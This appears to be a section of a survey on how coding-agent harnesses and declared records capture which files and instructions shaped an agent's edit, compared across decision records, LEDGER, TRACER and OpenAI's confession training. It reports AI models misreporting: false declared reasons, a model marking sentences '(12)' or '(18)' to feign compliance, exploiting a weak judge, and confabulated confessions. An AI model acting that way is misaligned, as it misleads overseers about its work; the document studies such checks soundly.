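Brueckner and colleagues, who all work for the company that makes the program, compared it with two other research platforms on 20 tasks. They scored the files each platform delivered, so the comparison did not test the log's accuracy.

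### An observed record for the `print()` edit

None of these formats has a standard field for which instruction files loaded and how much of each the model received. A harness could record this in a short table. In the invented example, the agent made its edit at 10:03:05:

| File | Hash of the text sent (first 8 characters) | Time loaded | Added by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | `9c41e7b2` | 10:02:11 | Harness, at launch | Loaded |
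| `export_data.py` | `27fd08a6` | 10:02:38 | File-reading tool | Loaded |
| `clean_data.py` | `e360b15c` | 10:02:46 | File-reading tool | Truncated after line 200 of 412 |
| `docs/logging.md` | None | None | None | Not read |

An investigator can search the repository's history for the version of AGENTS.md with the matching hash. If the harness removed comments before sending the file, the investigator must remove them in the same way before comparing hashes. The matching version includes "Use print() for progress messages." If the recorder worked correctly, this proves that the outdated line was in the context 54 seconds before the edit.

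The "truncated" label matters because truncation limits what the agent could have learned from the modules. If `clean_data.py` first uses the logger on line 88, the agent received that example, but if the first use is on line 305, it was cut off and the agent had only `export_data.py` to learn from. A record that listed both files only as "read" would not show this difference.

The label "not read" can rule out a source. If the text of `docs/logging.md` never entered the context, directly or through a summary, reading it in this session can't have influenced the edit. But the harness should use this label only when it has checked every route by which the text could have entered. A repository search, for example, could have returned a few lines from the file without the agent opening it.

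The record can't show whether the line in AGENTS.md influenced the agent's action. The session contains a single action, taken with the line present, and doesn't show what the agent would have done without it. The record would therefore be identical whether the line's influence was 0.75 or close to zero.

The record does make the missing test easier to run. It lists the inputs for the developer to remove, and the hashes identify the exact version of each file to restore first.

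### Storage, private data and outside changes

A complete record can become very large if the harness saves the full context at every step. Suppose a session has 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. Saving the full context each time would store 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 20.1 million tokens. Saving only the new text would store 200,000 tokens, and this works as long as each context begins with an exact copy of the previous one. After compaction, the harness needs to save a new full copy.

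Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping the record for at least 12 months, to satisfy the most common requirement in the regulations and standards they reviewed. During that time, it could expose any passwords, personal information or private source code that appeared in messages or tool results. Their draft recommends rules for removing sensitive text automatically.

It also suggests that an organisation could delete personal content but keep a cryptographic code, such as a hash, for later checks. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of AGENTS.md is the version the agent received, but it can't restore the text if every copy is gone. A hash also doesn't always protect a short secret, because an attacker can hash many likely passwords and look for a match.

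The IETF's *vCon Agent Session* proposes storing these records in vCon, a format for conversations that already has procedures for removing private data. IETF slides about the proposal give the example of deleting one piece of reasoning and keeping the rest. If the record was already signed, this deletion invalidates the signature. Someone must then sign the shortened record, and readers have to trust that the signer removed nothing else.

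Changes made outside the harness cause further gaps. If a colleague corrects AGENTS.md in a text editor, the file on disk no longer matches the recorded hash. The mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not who changed it or when. The same problem affects code after the agent has written it. If a formatting tool changes `print("Import finished")` to use single quotes, the line no longer matches its hash in Agent Trace. If a developer instead replaces it with a logger call and commits the change without a trace, `git blame` leads to a commit that doesn't record whether a person or an AI wrote the new line.

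## Which formats ask the agent to declare its sources, and are the declarations true?

The harness can show that an agent received AGENTS.md before it wrote `print()`, but not how the agent interpreted the file. A declared record, which the model fills in, can add the agent's purpose, the alternatives it considered, its assumptions and the source it believes it followed. Declared records differ in what the agent is asked to report, when it writes them and what a reader can check them against. In most, the agent is asked for reasons or supporting evidence, which is easier to check than a claim about which input changed the action.

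### A reason for every tool call

A harness can require the agent to submit a declaration with each action. For example, its shell tool might require the type of action and a reason in the agent's own words along with the command. The agent picks the type from a short fixed list, such as collecting information, changing the project, testing a hypothesis and checking finished work. If the agent leaves out the reason, the harness returns an error and doesn't run the command.

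The type records the agent's stated purpose, which the command alone may not show. An agent may run `pytest -q` to find out whether a suspected bug exists or to confirm that a finished repair works, and an ordinary log shows the same command in both cases. The harness can also check the type against the command. If the agent says it is collecting information but the command deletes a file, the harness can refuse the call without any information about the task.

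The reason is much harder to check. In the `print()` example, the agent might write "Add the progress message in the style of the neighbouring modules" and then use `print()`. That reason is specific enough to pass any simple test, but it is false, and a developer would have to open the modules to find out. The false reason is at least stored next to the edit.

An agent that gives its reason during the session still has the relevant text in its context, unlike one that explains itself after compaction. But the reason may still come after the choice. A model writes a tool call from start to finish, so if the command comes first, the model has already written it before it starts on the reason. Putting the reason first may change the command, because the model reads the reason while writing the command.

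### Decision records

When an agent gives a reason for every command, readers may struggle to find the few choices that matter, so some formats ask for a record only when the agent makes a technical decision. *agent decision record*, an add-on for Claude Code, has the agent write a short document when it chooses a library, a pattern or an architecture. The document begins with an ID, the time, the agent, the model, what triggered the decision, and a status such as "executed". *AgDR Decision Gate*, a version for Codex, requires the agent to compare the options and write the record before it implements its choice. *Decision Recording Protocol* (Freeman, 2026) instead gives agents a built-in tool called `record_decision`.

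The blog post *The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review* proposes attaching a "decision trace" to each commit. It covers the goal, the decisions and rejected alternatives, the assumptions, any corrections from the developer, the tools used, and the context loaded from files. For the `print()` edit, part of it might read:

- **Decision:** chose `print()` over the logger because the import script runs in a terminal.
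- **Assumption:** nobody needs the message in a log file.
- **Context loaded:** `AGENTS.md`, `export_data.py`, `clean_data.py`.

A reviewer would learn from the last line that AGENTS.md was among the inputs, and the harness could fill that line in from its own log. The first line could be a reason the agent made up at the end of the session. The post recommends having a model summarise the session at commit time, because most coding agents can't yet capture decisions as they happen. It also warns that an agent describing its own reasoning afterwards can "confabulate or sanitize".

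Jarmak says such records should contain at least enough for somebody else to reevaluate the choice. A label such as "selected tool A" gives the outcome but leaves out the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence available at the time. By this standard, the trace above should also quote the line from AGENTS.md and mention that both modules use a logger. A reviewer could then decide that the logger was the better choice, even without knowing what influenced the agent.

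Declared records can also become inputs for later agents. GitLab is still defining its *Decision log*, which would store a description, status, author and date for each decision. Agents would receive the log as context whenever they start planning. If an agent's made-up reason for using `print()` entered such a log, later agents could follow it as project policy.

There appears to be no published test of whether agents fill in any of these decision records accurately.

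### Labels for facts, guesses and outdated sources

A record would be easier to judge if it labelled each source as observed, inferred, assumed or superseded. None of the formats described here uses exactly these four labels, but the research assistant K-Dense BYOK comes close. Its application labels links between actions and files as "observed", "inferred" or "declared".

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates facts (accountable observations), assertions (the agent's own descriptions) and signals (an evaluator's judgements). In one example, software extracts three exceptions from a case file and logs them as facts. The agent's conclusion, "one material issue, recommend bind", goes into the same log as an assertion and can't change the facts. The labels show where an entry came from, but an entry labelled as a fact may still be wrong if the software misread the file.

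The same log stores which exceptions a person had seen when they approved a case. If another exception turns up later, software can detect that the approval did not take it into account. A coding agent's record could similarly list what the agent had read before each edit.

Labels such as "pending", "decided" and "executed" describe the decision, not the evidence for it. The same is true of the status labels on architecture decision records, which software teams write for major design choices. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) says these records can be proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded, and that teams keep the superseded ones instead of deleting them.

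The record needs two fields, one for how the writer knows something ("observed", "inferred" or "assumed") and one for whether it still applies ("superseded"). In the `print()` example, the agent observed the line in AGENTS.md, and the line was also out of date. The harness can fill in the second field when a newer version of a file replaces an older one. It can't determine whether the logger in the modules supersedes the instruction in AGENTS.md, because the two sources conflict on that point.

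### Explaining an edit afterwards

CopilotLens, a prototype by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Autocomplete*, works with an existing open-source coding agent and needs no declaration from it during the task. When the agent has finished, CopilotLens shows a short summary of the changes to each file. If the developer asks about one change, a model analyses it against the entire codebase and presents three things:

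- "codebase influences", which are the classes, functions or documents that "likely guided" the change, each with a link;
- the coding conventions the change follows;
- alternative ways to write the code.

The links let a developer check that the named code exists and resembles the change. They don't show that the agent used that code, or even opened the file, because the analysis starts from the finished code. If another script in the repository used `print()`, CopilotLens could name it as an influence on the import script even if the agent had never read it.

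Ye and colleagues chose this approach because methods that inspect a model's internals usually require access that commercial vendors don't give. Their design therefore works with any agent, but "likely guided" is a guess by a model that took no part in the agent's work. They had planned an evaluation but not yet run it.

### Comments that explain a rule

A declared reason can also explain a rule instead of an action. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that instruction files accumulate old rules because nobody remembers why the rules are there. Deleting a rule safely requires knowing what would go wrong without it. Testing one rule at a time can miss duplicates, and the median file in the study had 39 instructions, which is too many to test in every combination (about 550 billion). Noting the reason when the rule is written takes almost no effort by comparison.

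The study followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its lifetime. Developers became less likely to delete an instruction as it aged, which is the opposite of what should happen if they were clearing out stale rules. Chakrabarti models the chance that the original reason is still recoverable after *a* commits as

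*ρ*(*a*) = e^(−*ba*).

The deletion data give *b* = 0.222, so the chance halves about every 3.1 commits (ln 2 / 0.222). The half-life is inferred from the pattern of deletions, since developers were not asked what they remembered. Only 0.9% of instructions had a recorded reason.

The proposed remedy is to put a comment beside each rule for whoever maintains the file next, and to hide it from the agent that does the coding task. For the outdated line in AGENTS.md, the comment might say, "Added because logger messages did not appear in the terminal. Delete once they do." Developers could already keep such notes in CLAUDE.md as block-level HTML comments, which Claude Code strips before passing the file's contents to the agent.

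To test the idea, Chakrabarti hid a benchmark task's instructions but kept its automated checks. A maintaining model had to infer the instructions from vague failure reports. It could attach a comment to each rule, recording the failure that led to the rule, the suspected cause and the result so far. After 51 rounds, prompts with comments were 1.4% larger than the reference instructions, while prompts without comments were 211.3% larger. Both kinds satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements.

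Some control tests address whether the content of a comment matters. Maintainers that read comments from unrelated tasks produced equally short prompts, but these satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements. Replacing the structured comments with free-form stories removed almost all of the benefit. In a small test on real repositories, agents satisfied 44.2% of the instructions tested with comments that a model reconstructed from the project's history, and 37.6% after a maintainer trimmed the files without comments.

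These results show that the comments were useful, but Chakrabarti did not check whether they were true. Many contain guesses, such as that a cut-off reply "may indicate token limit". Comments can also go out of date. Even a true comment only explains why somebody wrote the rule, while a developer asking about the `print()` edit wants to know whether the agent followed it.

### Linking claims to evidence

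Other formats start with a statement and identify what supports it. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) does this for written text by pairing each claim with a packet of evidence, a label for how the two relate, and a recommendation on whether the author should review the claim. Two 2026 systems apply similar ideas to agents.

LEDGER, by Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, leaves the working agent alone and gives the job to a second one. It first copies the session transcript from Codex and sorts it into records by fixed rules. A tracing agent then groups these records into steps and phases, and draws links of six types:

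| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work |
| Uses | A step takes a file or other resource as input |
| Produces | A step creates or changes something |
| Informs | Evidence shapes a later analysis, plan or action |
| Checked by | A later step tests a change or result |
| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim or choice |

In one demonstration, Codex added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a check for them and a new test, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned only one passing run, while LEDGER's graph showed which test covered each behaviour.

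"Informs" is the link closest to influence, and a tracing agent might draw one from AGENTS.md to the `print()` edit. It would be inferring that link from the transcript, as any reviewer would. Kim and colleagues accept that the links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and they keep the original records visible so that readers can check the links. They present two case studies and no accuracy figures. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that signing the graph wouldn't make its links correct.

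*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to declare its own sources accurately. The model answers questions about images with tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. With every sentence of its answer, it names the tool call that supports the sentence, the relevant part of the result, and one of three relations between them: quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference.

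An automated verifier then asks whether the tool call exists, whether the cited evidence is genuine, and whether it supports the sentence in the way the model states. Each check scores 1 or 0, and a citation is valid only if all three score 1. The training reward is

*R* = *R*_answer × *R*_trace × (*w*₀ + *w*₁ × cited calls / all calls),

where *R*_answer is 1 for a correct answer, *R*_trace is 1 only if every citation is valid, and *w*₀ and *w*₁ are fixed weights. One bad citation therefore reduces the whole reward to zero. If a model's citations were each valid 90% of the time, independently of each other, an answer with three of them would pass only 73% of the time.

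After ordinary training on examples, the model's citations had an F1 of 70.7% against the reference records. Reinforcement learning raised this to 90.5%, the best accuracy figure for any of these source declarations. In one case, the model ran text recognition but cited only an image description and a web search, which suggests the text recognition was unnecessary.

Yu and colleagues state that their checks don't prove that the model used the evidence it cites. To prepare the data, they used a form of ablation, removing each cited piece of evidence and running the task again. But they kept a record if either the answer or its citations changed, so a citation could pass this filter even if the model gave the same answer without the evidence and just cited something else. The checks also rely on another language model, and the tasks involve no coding.

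A coding agent could probably be trained to cite files in the same way. It would support the claim "The project uses `print()` for progress messages" with a quotation from AGENTS.md, and a verifier could confirm that claim from the quotation. The verifier could not confirm "I used `print()` because of AGENTS.md", since the file is evidence of the project's convention but not of why the agent acted.

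### Confessions

OpenAI has tested declarations about instructions more directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, the confession, which a model writes after its main answer when a system message asks for it. The confession has three parts:

1. a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied;
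2. an analysis of whether it satisfied each one;
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time, separately from ordinary tasks.

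In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter appear to comply. In its confession, it marked that instruction as not satisfied and noted that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on different kinds of task, which its researchers had designed to provoke scheming, reward hacking, broken instructions and made-up facts. Each response fell into one of four groups:

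| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer broke an instruction** | True positive | False negative |
| **Answer complied** | False positive | True negative |

False negatives averaged 4.4% across the tests. OpenAI describes this as the probability that the model both breaks an instruction and fails to confess, so the share of violations it leaves out also depends on how often it breaks instructions. At that rate, 1,000 responses would include 44 unconfessed violations. Those would be 11% of all violations if the model broke an instruction in 400 responses, but 44% if it did so in only 100.

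Almost all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is encouraging about deliberate concealment, but less so about whether agents can report their sources. A coding agent that wrongly credits the surrounding code may not know that AGENTS.md influenced it, and a reward for honesty can't make it report an influence it doesn't know about.

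### Can the judge be misled?

The reward model can't determine with certainty whether an answer complied, so a model might learn to write confessions that are convincing rather than true. OpenAI expects training to favor honest confessions because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a consistent false one.

Its researchers tested this by using a deliberately weak judge to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which scored higher while their true quality fell. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation. Confessing was apparently the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions. However, a stronger evaluator decided which violations were real, so the experiment provides little evidence about violations that this evaluator would also miss.

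The objection is strongest for faults that are subtle and hard to explain. Suppose the judge would detect an omitted fault 1% of the time, but would wrongly mark an honest description of it as inaccurate 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model gets a higher reward on average by leaving the fault out and reporting a minor one instead. Developers could give the judge more computing time than the model gets, or train on tasks where they have planted the faults themselves.

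For claims about sources, even a strong judge would need ablation results to tell a true account from a plausible false one.

Models can also confess to things they didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models without confession training about four traits that nobody had trained into them, such as making up citations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to the traits in 17.5–20% of its answers to the relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden behaviour to confess gave a detailed, bad-sounding confession, and its details depended largely on the question. An agent asked "Which instruction made you ignore our logger?" might name one that it never followed.

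Confession training adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for its main work, so it could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest persona in a small add-on set of parameters that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the persona can't alter the model's ordinary behaviour.

### An instruction can apply without mattering

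A confession lists the instructions that applied to an answer, which is a different thing from the inputs that caused it. A good confession for the `print()` edit might contain:

- Use `print()` for progress messages (AGENTS.md): complied.
- Follow the conventions of the existing code (implicit): did not comply.
- Ambiguity: AGENTS.md and the neighbouring modules disagree.

This is far more useful than "I matched the surrounding code", because it names the file to correct and reveals the conflict. But the line in AGENTS.md applied and the agent complied with it, so every entry would still be correct even if ablation showed that the line had made almost no difference.

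An influential input can also be missing from an accurate confession. A list of instructions has no obvious place for an old example in a test file, or for a guess in a subagent's summary, since neither tells the agent to do anything. The formats described so far divide up the question in different ways:

| Format | What the record declares | When | What a reader can check it against | Test of accuracy |
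|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for each tool call | Purpose and type of act | With the action | The command | None known |
| Decision record | Options, choice, assumptions | Before the work or at commit | The code and the log | None known |
| CopilotLens | Code that "likely guided" a change | After the task | The linked code | Planned |
| Rationale comment | Why a rule exists | When the rule is written | Project history, past failures | Usefulness only |
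| LEDGER | Links between claims, actions and files | During the session, by a second agent | The transcript | None |
| TRACER | Evidence for each sentence | With the answer | Tool results | Yes, on image questions |
| Confession | Applicable instructions and compliance | After the answer | The instructions and the answer | Yes, for compliance |

### A valid record can be false

Software can easily confirm that an agent has filled in a form. Brandes separates this from three other properties of a decision record, which are easy to confuse with it:

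| Property | Question about the `print()` record | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Does it have the required fields and structure? | Software |
| Adequacy | Are the entries specific enough to use? | A reader |
| Fidelity | Is what it says about the decision true? | Evidence from outside the record |
| Merits | Was `print()` the right choice? | A review of the decision itself |

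To show how little the first property guarantees, Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, introducing one defect into each copy. Validation against the record's schema, which defines its fields and their types, rejected all 51 copies with a missing required property. It accepted the other 113, which had empty answers, missing specialised fields or contradictions between fields. Brandes chose the defects and wrote the schema, so these numbers don't estimate how often validation fails on real records. Even so, a record could pass with no text in any of the 19 fields meant to explain the decision.

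Brandes designed three further checks to catch the remaining defects, and they did, but they could not detect false statements. In one invented record, two of three annotators chose the winning label for an item in a dataset. Brandes changed the record to say the vote was unanimous, and it still passed every check. Detecting the change would require comparing the record with the annotation platform's own log, because a true record and a false one can have exactly the same form.

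Real records have similar weaknesses. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content or accounts, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so the counts are approximate. A coding agent required to fill in a "source" field can also write "project conventions" every time.

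Brandes also borrows a principle from American administrative law. Courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, and treat later ones with suspicion as "post hoc rationalization". One of the checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. This makes sense for a committee, but a coding agent can write a rationalisation within seconds of an edit, so a timestamp soon after the decision is weak evidence that the agent's record is honest.

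### A declared record for the `print()` edit

In the invented example, a harness could ask the agent to fill in the following record just before its edit. The "basis" column says how the agent knows each entry:

| Field | Agent's entry | Basis | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Add `print("Import finished")` to `import_data.py` | Planned | Log and diff |
| Instruction | `AGENTS.md`: "Use print() for progress messages" | Observed | Log of loaded text |
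| Code read | `export_data.py` and the first 200 lines of `clean_data.py`, both using the logger | Observed | Log, then reading the code |
| Conflict | The instruction and the code disagree | Inferred | Reading both |
| Source the edit agrees with | `AGENTS.md` | Inferred | Comparing the edit with both |
| Assumption | The instruction is still current | Assumed | Project history or a maintainer |
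| Believed influence | The line in `AGENTS.md` | Inferred | Ablation |
| Prediction | A 20% chance of `print()` without that line | Inferred | Ablation |

The harness has a record of what the agent received, so it should fill in the "instruction" and "code read" rows itself where it can. The agent would then have fewer chances to make a mistake and could focus on describing the conflict and the assumption. A developer could check most of the other rows in a few minutes. For example, if the agent had named the neighbouring modules as the source its edit agreed with, the developer could disprove that by looking at the logger calls.

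Checking the last two rows requires rerunning the agent without the line. In the earlier invented ablation, the agent used `print()` in 15 of 100 such runs, so a prediction of 20% would be close, and the agent would be right to credit the line. If the agent had used `print()` in 88 of those runs, both rows would be wrong, but the six rows above them would be just as accurate.
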